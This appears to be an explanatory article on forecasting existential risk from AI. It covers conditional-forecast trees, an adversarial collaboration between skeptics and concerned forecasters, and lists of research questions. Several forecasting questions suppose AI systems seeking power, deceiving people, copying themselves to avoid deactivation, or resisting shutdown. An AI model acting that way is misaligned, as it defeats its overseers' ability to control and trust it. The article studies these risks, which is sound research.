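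| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 1.59% | 54% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 2030 | 39% | 1.37% | 25% | 0.18% |
| A leading lab's AI deceives people in a costly incident | 2030 | 32% | 0.98% | 66% | 0.85% |
| AI enters the control of nuclear weapons | 2030 | 18% | 0.68% | Not asked | Not asked |
| AI spending is huge, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 38% | 0.54% | 19% | 10.19% |
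| Nobody has built an aligned AGI | 2070 | 34% | 0.37% | 46% | 14.71% |
| AI wins a well-known bet on the Turing test (platform question) | 2030 | 43% | 0.27% | 57% | 0.15% |
| AI does executives' jobs, or research productivity soars | 2050 | 21% | 0.26% | 46% | 1.12% |
| Social institutions decline | 2050 | 31% | 0.26% | 43% | 0.25% |
| AI arms race without a clear winner | 2030 | 39% | 0.26% | 38% | 0.37% |
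| A machine outscores graduate students in a broad exam (platform question) | 2040 | 53% | 0.14% | 60% | 4.19% |
| AI buys goods and services on its own at scale | 2030 | 35% | 0.02% | 54% | 0.98% |

The answer to the most valuable question about events by 2030 would remove, on average, less than 4% of a superforecaster's uncertainty and just over 1% of an expert's. Mara's invented question about a blackout was worth nearly four times as much to her. No single event on this list is therefore likely to settle today's disagreement about the risk by the end of the decade.

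The two highest scores each depended heavily on one person. For the question about people losing access to money, voting and other services, this was a respondent whose own score was 25%. Of the other seven, three wouldn't have changed their estimate if the event happened, and one would have lowered it. Two months earlier, quick answers from the respondent with the 25% score had given the same question, with identical wording, a score of 1.8%. That person's score for the question about pathogens fell from 43% in the quick round to 1.2% in the careful one, though the researchers had finished writing that question in the meantime.

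Other questions had lower averages but broader support. When McCaslin and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the power-seeking question beat the other later questions in 87% of comparisons, and the question about a million deaths did so in 67%. The superforecasters agreed most about the value of the pathogens question, although nobody gave it more than 5.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest it did well because it requires only that misuse become feasible, not that anybody actually misuse the technology. Forecasters who disagree about human motives can still agree that such a finding would matter.

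The best questions may also have come largely from one interviewee. The published codes for the questions begin with 24 different pairs of letters, which evidently identify the 24 interviewees. The questions about lost access to services, a million deaths and the absence of an aligned AGI share one pair, so they make up the path described earlier. For each group in each period, the top-ranked question is one of these three. An organisation that used the same method with only five or six interviews might easily miss such a person.

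### A tree from the superforecasters

To build a tree, the researchers needed forecasts for combinations of events as well as individual events. Seven of the superforecasters estimated the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of answers to four questions about pathogens, lost access to services, a million deaths and power-seeking.

A simplified version of the tree has two forks. The first, in 2030, is whether experts have judged that somebody could probably make an extinction-level pathogen within 70 years for under $5 million. The second, in 2050, is whether AI has killed a million people and the response was ineffective. The superforecasters started with a 0.94% estimate of extinction. They gave a 2.82% chance that the answer at both forks would be yes, which would raise their estimate to 6.21%. A no at both would roughly halve their starting estimate.

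In the full tree, answering yes to all four questions would multiply the skeptics' estimate by 10.7, to about 10%, and answering no to all four would cut it to about 0.3%. Even after all four warnings, the skeptics would be less worried than the concerned experts were before any of them. These are averages of small groups, but they suggest that the concerned experts' worry rests mostly on something other than these four events.

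The starting point of 0.94% was nearly four times the 0.25% of the July 2023 survey. Between that survey and early 2024, two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates, one of them to 4.2%, while the other five didn't change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues think that news or working through the scenarios may explain the revisions. In either case, something outside the tree raised these two estimates about as much as a serious warning inside it would have raised the group's.

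The experts never rated combinations, so they have no equivalent tree. McCaslin and colleagues instead took the experts' starting estimate of about 17% and adjusted it by the experts' average reaction to each question. If AI systems shut many people out of services by 2030, the estimate would rise to about 32%. If no developers had to shut down a power-seeking system by 2050, it would fall to about 10%.

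A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was surprised that a warning would make experts so much more worried. A frightening incident suggests that AI is dangerous, but it might also lead governments and companies to take the danger seriously, which would lower the risk. The reader added that the most dangerous systems would probably be good at not giving warnings. The institute agreed that the question was worth studying and hoped to find out which kinds of AI behaviour would change policymakers' responses.

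The question about a million deaths avoids much of this difficulty because the deaths count only if the response fails. The interviewee who described people losing access to services had also specified an inadequate response, but the writing team left that condition out. Experts who rated the question about services therefore had to guess how the world would react, and two who agreed about the danger from AI could give different answers because they expected different reactions.

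### Against the popular questions

To find out whether the interviews were worthwhile, McCaslin and colleagues compared the questions they produced with those already on forecasting platforms, where members of the public predict events. They collected 265 AI questions due to resolve in 2027 or later, nearly all from Metaculus and Manifold, and chose ten with many participants. The best of these was whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It scored 0.28% with the superforecasters. Questions about whether an AI could make a high-quality film on request, or whether a language model could beat a leading grandmaster at chess, scored almost zero.

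Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions about events by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as valuable on average (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as valuable, but that difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10), partly because there were fewer questions and one had an extreme score.

Even without the exceptional interviewee's three questions, which include the two whose high value came mostly from a single respondent, the other ten average about six times the value of the platform questions. It is also plausible that the platforms have few good questions, because people there choose what they enjoy forecasting and nobody rewards them for finding warning signs. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that popular questions are often interesting in themselves and that a deliberate search for informative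 ones ought to do better.

The comparison still leaves doubt about how much the interviews themselves contributed. The researchers screened the interview questions for value, partly with the same superforecasters who later rated them, but chose the platform questions for popularity. They also limited the number of platform questions by well-known figures, such as the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, because these seemed popular mainly because of who wrote them. A fairer comparison would have screened all 265 platform questions the same way as the interview questions.

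It's hard to say how much this screening helped. The filter's scores for the 2030 questions barely predicted their careful scores, so it can't have been very good at finding the best questions. It may have been better at removing bad ones, because the two questions with the lowest careful scores for 2030 also scored very badly in the quick round. The two questions picked at random from the bottom half scored 0.02% and 0.26%, about the same as the platform questions. They are too few to show that a typical interview question is no better than a popular one, but they don't support the ninefold advantage either.

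The result also comes only from the superforecasters. The experts rated just two platform questions, ranking the Turing test bet last of 13 but the exam against graduate students third, ahead of nine of the 11 interview questions they saw. And the superforecasters weren't typical platform users, as they had already taken part in the institute's long adversarial collaboration with concerned experts. They knew the reasoning behind many of the interview questions, which may have helped them see why an answer would matter.

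The interviews raised subjects that forecasting platforms had neglected. Three of the researchers sorted the questions from both sources into categories, and a question could belong to more than one.

| Category | Interview questions | Platform questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities and investment | 36% | 48% |
| Society, politics and the economy | 24% | 33% |
| Alignment | 20% | 12% |
| Harm caused by AI | 20% | 7% |

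One researcher then compared 31 interviewees' ideas about alignment with the most similar platform questions. Existing questions wholly or mostly covered only two of the ideas, and 17 were mostly or completely new. The largest gaps were in questions about power-seeking AI and developers' attitudes to safety. One interviewee had suggested that a new generation of machine learning researchers might grow up with a culture that favoured alignment. The closest platform question was whether experts in 2050 would think that the worries of the 2020s had been justified. The ratings are subjective, since one team member made them all, but they don't depend on anyone's forecasts or on the unreliable filter.

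Many of the new questions also combined two subjects, which platform questions rarely do. One example is an AI accident that kills hundreds of people, followed by a second accident because nobody acted on the first. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that most of the very best questions have this form. Adding a condition makes a yes answer more alarming but less likely, so it doesn't always raise the score.

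### Where experts and superforecasters differed

Both groups found value in the questions about lost access to services and power-seeking AI, but they disagreed sharply about some others. The experts ranked the question about the absence of an aligned AGI by 2070 highest, while the superforecasters ranked it seventh of the 13 that both groups rated. The superforecasters ranked the pathogens question fourth, and the experts ranked it twelfth.

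McCaslin and colleagues conclude that superforecasters respond most to concrete harm, while experts respond to harm, to advanced capabilities and to whether anyone has solved alignment. In the interviews, 15 of the 21 experts named something related to alignment as a warning sign, and ten named a concrete harm. The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar split in its adversarial collaboration. That isn't independent support, because the same eight superforecasters took part in both studies and the experts came from the same pool of candidates.

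The researchers cautiously suggest that governments may learn less about existential risk than people assume by monitoring AI's capabilities and the money invested in it. Their own figures fit this suggestion poorly, since the experts' third-best question was about a capability, a machine matching graduate students, and the superforecasters' third-best was about revenue. With four to six experts per question, the exact order could easily change in a larger survey.

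The experts also expected to learn far more from distant events than from near ones. Their average was 5.9% of the maximum for questions due between 2040 and 2070, and 0.63% for those due by 2030. The difference was significant (p = .043) and held when any one question or respondent was removed. The superforecasters' averages differed little, at 1.5% and 1.2%. If the experts are right about their own reactions, the answers available by 2030 will do little to change their minds, and many of the decisions they care about may come before the more informative answers.

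The two groups differ in occupation, forecasting skill and opinion, so McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether experts value alignment questions because of what they know or because they were already worried. Adding a group of skeptical AI researchers, or of worried superforecasters, would help separate these explanations.

### Making it cheaper, and later uses

The method took a lot of work. The team conducted the interviews, wrote up dozens of questions and then struggled to get them rated, because experts were happy to talk but much less willing to give probabilities. McCaslin and colleagues recommend the full process only for important subjects with plenty of funding. For other subjects they suggest shorter interviews and only one or two written questions from each. Language models or paid members of the public could write or filter the questions. The interview guide adds that dropping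 the third date would save 10 to 15 minutes, and that the 10% minimum could be higher, since people may fixate on 10% when more likely events would make better questions.

The quick filter was already the cheapest and least reliable stage, so an even cheaper replacement could make the results worse. Asking interviewees how likely their events are would take a minute or two each and give every question an immediate score from the person who understands it best. The researchers could then compare those scores with other people's ratings before paying for longer surveys.

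To see whether the public would forecast such questions, McCaslin and colleagues put the ultimate question and four of the best indicators on Metaculus, along with pairs of questions about extinction with and without each indicator. They also posted them on Manifold, where people bet with play money. They suspected that technical questions would be less fun to forecast. In a copy of the Manifold market, *Conditional on the following events*, several prices for extinction under different conditions lie between 4% and 13%, well above the superforecasters' averages. Those prices are weak evidence, because the market runs until 2100 and no trader could collect after extinction.

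Conditional questions that resolve sooner would better test whether people's conditional forecasts mean anything. Forecasters in Metaculus' 14-month *Conditional Cup* (2023) predicted how likely an event was if another event happened and if it didn't, with a new pair of questions each week. Only one forecast in each pair can be scored, because the other's condition never occurs, so a fair test needs many pairs. The institute has also tried conditional trees on baseball games, whose results arrive within hours, and McCaslin and colleagues propose trying them on nuclear policy and climate change.

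Molly also suggests that one person could take the structure of another's tree and replace its probabilities with her own, since correcting a flawed model is easier than building one from nothing. The two could then see whether they disagree about how likely an event is or about what it would imply. The interviewees' trees can't fully support this comparison, because nobody recorded how likely the interviewees thought their events were.

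In its later work, the Forecasting Research Institute also uses conditional policy forecasts to identify promising responses to global problems, according to *About FRI*. These forecasts need more care than a tree of warnings because someone choosing a policy needs to know what that policy would cause. If governments mostly adopt strict rules when AI already looks dangerous, a forecaster could correctly expect more risk in worlds with strict rules even though the rules reduce it.

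## Opposing camps searching for questions together

The experts interviewed for *Conditional Trees* came up with their warning signs without an opponent present. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in which concerned and skeptical people looked for informative questions together. Rosenberg and colleagues described the study in a long report in March 2024, and a version was published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

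The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term adversarial collaboration. In such a collaboration, each side must show that it can describe the other's view fairly. The two then agree in advance what evidence would require either of them to change its view, often with a neutral arbiter. Kahneman published one such study in 2001, on the conjunction fallacy, with Ralph Hertwig as his opponent and Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) proposes a version for forecasters, in which rival schools of thought bet their reputations on divisive questions and keep scorecards so that the losers honour the bets. Philip Tetlock also worked on the AI study.

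Psychologists who disagree can usually run an experiment to see who was right. No experiment can settle whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100, so the participants in the AI study could only agree on what evidence to watch for, most of which will not arrive until 2030.

### Eight weeks of argument

The study followed the institute's 2022 tournament, in which the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed its forecasts much over four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share good arguments. Critics of the tournament said that discussion had tailed off and that few participants could make a good case for the risk. The institute therefore kept the new study small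 and gave participants more time and help.

The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. The institute found them through recommendations, first from staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and expected their estimates to be above 10%. Because the institute chose people for their disagreement, the study can show how the two camps reason but not how common either view is.

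The skeptics prepared by reading essays on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Everyone debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and tried to think of cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

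The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions that people spent about ten minutes each on, and chose four for about an hour's work. Nearly all the questions would have answers by 2030.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Concerned, start | Concerned, end | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 20% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
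| Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Highest | 65% | 55% | 3% | 2% |
| Lowest | 4% | 2.4% | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% |

The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they didn't clearly become more worried. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the skeptics' arguments don't seem to have been the main cause. Three of the six credited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived, and a fifth had moved some probability to an AI takeover that stopped short of existential catastrophe. The sixth gave no reason.

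These changes also raise a doubt about the method, because people may be poor judges of what will change their minds, even after weeks of thinking about it. Concerned participants often said that particular new policies would barely affect their estimates, but within two months several of them had changed their estimates a lot in response to policy news.

### The best shared crux

One question stood out as likely to bring members of the two groups closer together. It concerned METR, then called ARC Evals, an organisation that tests whether AI systems have dangerous abilities. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median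 skeptic 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the value of discrimination for each of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. This question, counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions, was expected to reduce disagreement the most for 49 pairs. The next-best question ranked first for only seven.

Their worked example uses the pair with the median score, whom they call Blake and Yael.

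| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If evaluators found the abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more. Their disagreement would shrink only if nobody had found the abilities by 2030, because Yael would then worry a little less.

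Combining their odds gives the finding a 22% chance, and at that probability their expected disagreement falls by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues translate this into about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap. But the percentage comes from the divergence measure, and averaging the gaps in points directly gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

Yael shouldn't expect the question to narrow the gap. By the averaging rule, her present estimate already allows for both answers, so at her own 31.5% probability of bad news, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. At Blake's 15%, it shrinks by about 1.8 points. The 5% reduction is a compromise between their estimates of how likely bad news is. For another pair, Riley and Flint, the same question appears to remove 23% of the disagreement. Riley thinks the finding is 55% likely and Flint 1%, so the calculation uses a compromise of 10%. At Riley's own probability,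 the reduction would be about 2%.

Concerned participants also disagreed about what finding the abilities would mean. Some would worry more because it would suggest faster progress, while others would worry less because the evaluators would have caught the problem in time or because governments might respond. The group's median risk estimate stayed at 25% if evaluators found the abilities and fell to about 23% if they didn't.

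The median skeptic's estimate of existential risk from AI would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Skeptics mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said real demonstrations would shift their views. One exception, James, pointed out that models might only barely have the abilities, and that having an ability in a test isn't the same as using it to harm people. He also expected people to respond to such a finding by strengthening their safeguards.

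### What each side wanted to know

Apart from the METR question, each group's best cruxes had little value for the other group. The table gives each group's median probability for each event, followed by the question's median percentage of maximum VOI.

| Event by 2030 (shortened) | Concerned: chance | Concerned: value | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 2.43% | 3% | 0% |
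| Two major powers are in a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 2.04% | 2% | 0.00% |
| Most careful thinkers accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 1.51% | 5% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find the abilities in the METR question | 25% | 1.35% | 1% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 0.43% | 5% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 0% | 20% | 0.45% |
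| Developers disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% | 0.38% | 5% | 0.04% |
| An AI sways a democratic election on its own | 2% | 0.09% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

The concerned group mostly wanted to know about alignment, and the skeptics about lethal technology and AI systems that seek power. Many skeptics thought extinction was unlikely because killing everybody is so hard, so more effective ways of killing people would matter to them. Concerned participants tended to assume that a sufficiently capable AI could kill everybody, and worried about whether it would try.

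The most valuable question for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of the five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question wouldn't change their own estimates. That question was therefore the most likely to widen the gap, by about 10% for the median pair.

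Such a question is a poor guide for research, however. Alignment researchers' opinions in 2030 will reflect everything that has happened in AI by then, so a high score doesn't show which development would matter.

Individuals also varied a lot around these medians. When Rosenberg and colleagues took each person's highest-scoring question, the median value rose to 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the skeptics. These figures probably overstate the questions' value, because the highest of more than 30 hasty and uncertain scores is likely to be high partly by chance.

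### Trouble with the wording

Six questions had no value to the median person in either group. One was whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release. Two others were about instrumental convergence, which both groups considered important to the risk. The problem with those two seems to have been how the researchers turned the idea into specific questions.

One of these questions required four peer-reviewed examples of AI models independently showing instrumental convergence. A concerned participant thought this would be easy to demonstrate and so wouldn't update much on it. Another said his forecasts were "essentially meaningless" because they depended so heavily on who was judging. The other question asked whether 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists and other scientists would agree with the theory. Neither score is strong evidence of how people would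 react to an AI that clearly behaved this way.

The METR question had problems too. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong found several of the definitions confusing. The reader thought one criterion would be much harder than the others for a leading model that runs on specialised hardware, because meeting it would take a team of human engineers. If the criteria differ that much in difficulty, a "no" in 2030 might only mean that models had failed the hardest one. Concerned participants who planned to worry less after a "no" would then have less reason to do so.

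Participants' answers also changed when they had more time to think. One question was whether AI would cause two separate disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant said such disasters would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37%. After an hour on a more detailed version, the median was 17%, below the group's starting point, though individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The median presumably fell because some people had begun to think about how the world would respond.

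Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that people can picture different events when they read the same question, a problem that better wording can reduce but not remove. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system defying a powerful government, while a skeptic pictures a trivial incident that technically meets the criteria. They will then give very different conditional forecasts, even if they would react in the same way to the same event.

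### Four explanations for the disagreement

The researchers tested four possible reasons why the two groups disagreed. One was that they hadn't engaged with each other's arguments. In a survey at the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists matched well. The skeptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment was hard, progress was fast and AI companies were under pressure to be careless. The concerned group knew that the skeptics thought extinction required many things to go wrong and doubted theories without evidence. Seven of the eleven skeptics and six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied with the other group.

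A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the skeptics' list of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one, that human survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The omission matters because this argument reverses the skeptics' main one. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems the better word. As the researchers acknowledge, people can list an opponent's arguments without finding them persuasive.

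The groups expected different things to happen by 2030, but no single question would have removed more than about 5 to 10% of the disagreement between typical members. The researchers don't find this surprising. They argue that if one question could close a large gap, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

Suppose, for example, that both groups would put the risk at 40% if some event happened by 2030 and at 0.1% if it didn't. For their overall estimates to be 20% and 0.12%, the concerned group must think the event is about 50% likely and the skeptics must think its chance is about one in 2,000. Such an extreme disagreement about a near-term event would be easy to spot and argue over, and eight weeks of discussion would probably have narrowed it.

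The argument fits the study's results. When the groups disagreed about an event's chances, they usually also disagreed about what it would imply. After a positive METR finding, for example, the median forecast would be 25% in the concerned group and 1% in the skeptical group. But the argument isn't a proof, because two people can have good private reasons for very different forecasts and no way to settle the disagreement before the date arrives. The researchers also acknowledge that 2030 may be too early to settle a question about 2100, or that they may have missed the best cruxes, and they invited readers to find better ones.

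The evidence for different long-term expectations was stronger. The concerned group put the total probability of extinction and other severe harms over a thousand years at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. These totals break down by period as follows.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
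| Not within the thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(These are medians for each row, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.)

Participants also gave the year in which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future and to have at least as much power over them as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Three skeptics said this would never happen. Some participants didn't think such a displacement would necessarily be bad.

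Both groups expected AI to outperform people in most economically relevant work by 2100, but the skeptics gave several reasons to expect a long delay after that. Some important tasks might continue to need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Machines might remain clumsy in the physical world long after mastering intellectual work. Developers might run out of useful training data, or societies might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be in wide use, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

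The two groups disagree more than is apparent from their thousand-year totals. The concerned group put the chance that an AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 at 12%, and the skeptics put it at 0.02%. They agree only when much milder outcomes also count and the period extends far beyond any that forecasters have practised on. Tetlock and colleagues found that experts could beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some topics but were much less accurate than over two years, and nobody has comparable evidence for forecasts over a thousand years.

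The two groups' forecasts of economic growth show how deeply they disagree about the long term. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. Every skeptic's forecast was lower than every concerned participant's. For the concerned group, this was the most valuable question in the study, worth 8.9% of the maximum. Yet across both groups, ten people thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it irrelevant. Some took it as evidence that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as evidence that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. If growth did exceed 15%, even people who agree today would therefore disagree about what it meant for the risk.

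The last explanation was that the groups differ about more than AI. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within decades. The concerned group thought the same of the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves, given how badly large mammals fared on most continents after humans arrived.

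Teshi, a concerned participant, said the two sides multiply different probabilities. Skeptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are four, each 20% likely given the ones before, the risk is 0.16%, close to the skeptical median. Concerned people list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If there are three, each 93% likely, survival has an 80% chance and the risk is 20%, the concerned median. The numbers of steps and their probabilities are invented, but both calculations are correct. The two sides disagree about what happens if nobody does anything special, and listing steps can't settle that.

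This explanation has the least formal evidence of the four. Rosenberg and colleagues base it on comments in the discussions and on how little each group trusted the other's experts, and they describe it as a set of observations rather than a full analysis.

### What the lack of movement means

Readers of the study drew opposite lessons from it. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the concerned group gave too much weight to arguments with many steps. Such arguments about the future are usually wrong, he wrote, and failing to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument isn't an exception. He also thought the concerned side had more to gain from being right, because people who work on AI safety would then be among the most important in history. He would have drawn a different conclusion if the superforecasters had moved to 1 or 2%.

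That is a serious argument, but it assumes more than the study can support. The superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions that resolved within two years, where expecting little change is often a good rule. The institute also selected them because they had already rejected the case for high risk in the tournament. So their refusal to move is weaker evidence than it would be from forecasters chosen at random.

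Another commenter suggested that the long arguments came from the position rather than the people holding it. Nobody has ever built an AGI, and no technology has ever killed everyone, so a skeptic can point to the past. Anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain, in several steps, how it would happen. A third commenter asked whether concerned people reason this way about other subjects, since doing so only about AI may be special pleading. Rosenberg and colleagues are considering the same question for future studies, and would also like to know whether trust in theoretical arguments correlates with forecasting accuracy.

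Concerned participants thought the skeptics gave such arguments too little weight. They thought historical rates were a bad guide to a technology that may change the world completely. The estimate depends mostly on which history is used, since the record of new technologies is reassuring but the record of species that met a more intelligent one is not. One of them denied that the case was long. He argued that people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, and that they don't know how to control what it would want. That version has two or three steps. Because the number of steps depends partly on who presents the argument, it isn't a neutral test of how far to trust it.

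Both sides may also hold their views for reasons unrelated to evidence. The researchers mention motivated reasoning, in which people favour conclusions that suit them, and worldviews that are hard to put into words. They noticed that the skeptics spent longer on each question and were better at meeting deadlines. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences, but nobody measured openness or diligence.

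Participants' strong interest in what their peers will think may mean that they follow their friends. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that something important had happened. The study can't separate these explanations. A follow-up could ask participants how much their views would change if their peers changed their minds for a stated reason, and how much their views would change if they learned that reason alone. A large difference would suggest that peers influence participants beyond the reason given.

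### Less formal attempts

Opponents can also look for common ground without making forecasts. In 2025 the magazine *Asterisk* published a joint essay by writers who had set out opposing views of the future of AI in two widely read works. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they predict that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did.

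The five agreed that alignment is an unsolved problem, that AI systems shouldn't control critical systems, and that more transparency from AI companies would help. They also agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built strong AGI, and that strong AGI, if it came soon, would not be a normal technology. Whether and when strong AGI will arrive is therefore a promising crux between the two teams.

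The joint essay is mainly a list of agreements, so readers can't tell from it how much any particular event would change its writers' minds. But it covers what governments and companies should do, which the institute's cruxes mostly left out. Two people can support the same reporting rules for different reasons without having to agree on how large the risk is.

Kokotajlo also took part in an "anti-debate" on AI policy with Dean Ball, who writes about the subject. According to Boeree, who shared the recording on the Effective Altruism Forum, the two began with an ordinary debate about whether governments should regulate advanced AI or leave it to the market. Each then had to make the best case for the other's view and attack his own, before they looked together for a compromise or a new solution. The institute's calls began with summaries of the other side's view, but asking people to attack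 their own position goes further and may bring out doubts they wouldn't mention while defending it. Boeree called the format experimental and asked viewers whom they had found more persuasive.

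## Turning an open question into testable claims

The adversarial collaboration's two questions about instrumental convergence seem to have lost what made the idea matter to participants. The same thing can happen whenever somebody makes a vague question precise. It is easier to notice if the person works through the change in steps:

1. State the question and the outcome it should help predict.
2. List what the answer depends on.
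3. Write each dependency as a claim that could turn out to be false (a sub-claim).
4. Choose something to observe for each claim.
5. Before looking, write down which results would count for the claim, which would count against it, and how strongly.

In his *detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asks how difficult AI alignment is likely to be and calls the question vague. He offers sharper versions, including how much of the value of a very good future people should expect to lose to misaligned AI, and how much developers would have to slow down to bring the chance of catastrophe below some level. Someone who thinks a month's delay would be enough, but that no company will accept one, would call alignment easy on the second version and still expect a heavy loss on the first.

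People most often skip the last step, which is estimating how likely a result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose Mara thinks a sub-claim is 50% likely. She expects a certain experimental result with 80% probability if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. That result would raise her confidence in the claim to 67%, and its absence would lower it to 25%. If she thought the result equally likely either way, the experiment couldn't change her mind, and she would know that before anyone paid for it.

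Evidence about a sub-claim is also weaker evidence about the ultimate question. Suppose Mara would put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if the claim is true and 5% if it is false, and her current estimate is 10%. Settling the claim would give her about 0.021 bits of information about catastrophe on average. The experiment would move her only to 11.7% or 7.5%, which gives her about 0.0034 bits, a sixth as much. When several sub-claims separate an experiment from the ultimate question, even a sound experiment may barely change anyone's p(doom), though it can still help a researcher decide what to try next.

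### Lists that include a method

For most of his questions, Karnofsky explains what people could do with an answer, how he would approach the question, and who is working on it. For example, good arguments about how hard alignment is would change what funders do. If the arguments showed that it is very hard, he thinks funders could spend a lot of money spreading them and pushing for coordination between countries and companies. If they showed that it isn't, funders could instead help the developers most likely to use powerful AI wisely to build it sooner.

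To work on the question, he would imagine that developers could suddenly build transformative AI within months using current techniques. He would write down the best safety plan he could think of for that situation, estimate the probability of catastrophe under it, and ask critics why their estimates differed. He would also draft many conditional claims, such as that the danger is low if certain experiments give certain results, and keep those he could defend.

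Karnofsky wrote that he couldn't easily describe even hypothetical experimental results that would substantially shift his view of how hard alignment is. To find an experiment that would, he suggests writing down a naive one, explaining in detail what is wrong with it, writing a better one, and repeating. In his naive example, researchers train a language model to give answers that hurried human raters consider helpful, honest and harmless, then check whether raters with more time agree. Agreement would be some evidence that training a model to look honest makes it honest. But a model that can fool hurried raters might fool careful ones too, so the next version might use questions whose answers the experimenters know and the raters don't.

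He would count it as progress if optimists and pessimists agreed on an experiment, even an unrealistic one, whose result would greatly change their views. Such an experiment would be a double crux. When he wrote the list, he knew of fewer than ten people who were highly focused on the problem or likely to produce noticeable insights about it within a year.

Nuño Sempere's *AI safety forecasting questions* (December 2023), which Open Philanthropy commissioned, is much longer and gives less detail on each question. It rates questions from one to three stars for importance and labels most of the three-star ones with one or more kinds of work that would suit them.

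| Kind of work | Example |
|---|---|
| Quick estimate from rough numbers | What fraction of labour will AI automate between 2023 and 2040? |
| Longer research project | How long after an AI could automate 65% of labour will an equally capable one be free to download? |
| Forecasting tournament | How much computation will the largest training run have used by 2030? |
| Forecast that may be impossible to settle | How much risk of extinction or AI takeover comes from the first training run ten times the size of GPT-4's? |
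| Data gathering | By what year will 15% of US patents be for designs generated mainly by AI? |

Sempere admits that the line between a tournament question and one that can't be settled is fairly arbitrary. Metaculus wants explicit rules for settling a question, while Manifold accepts looser questions. He also proposes a "resolution council", a panel that would give its best estimate when no public source could settle the question.

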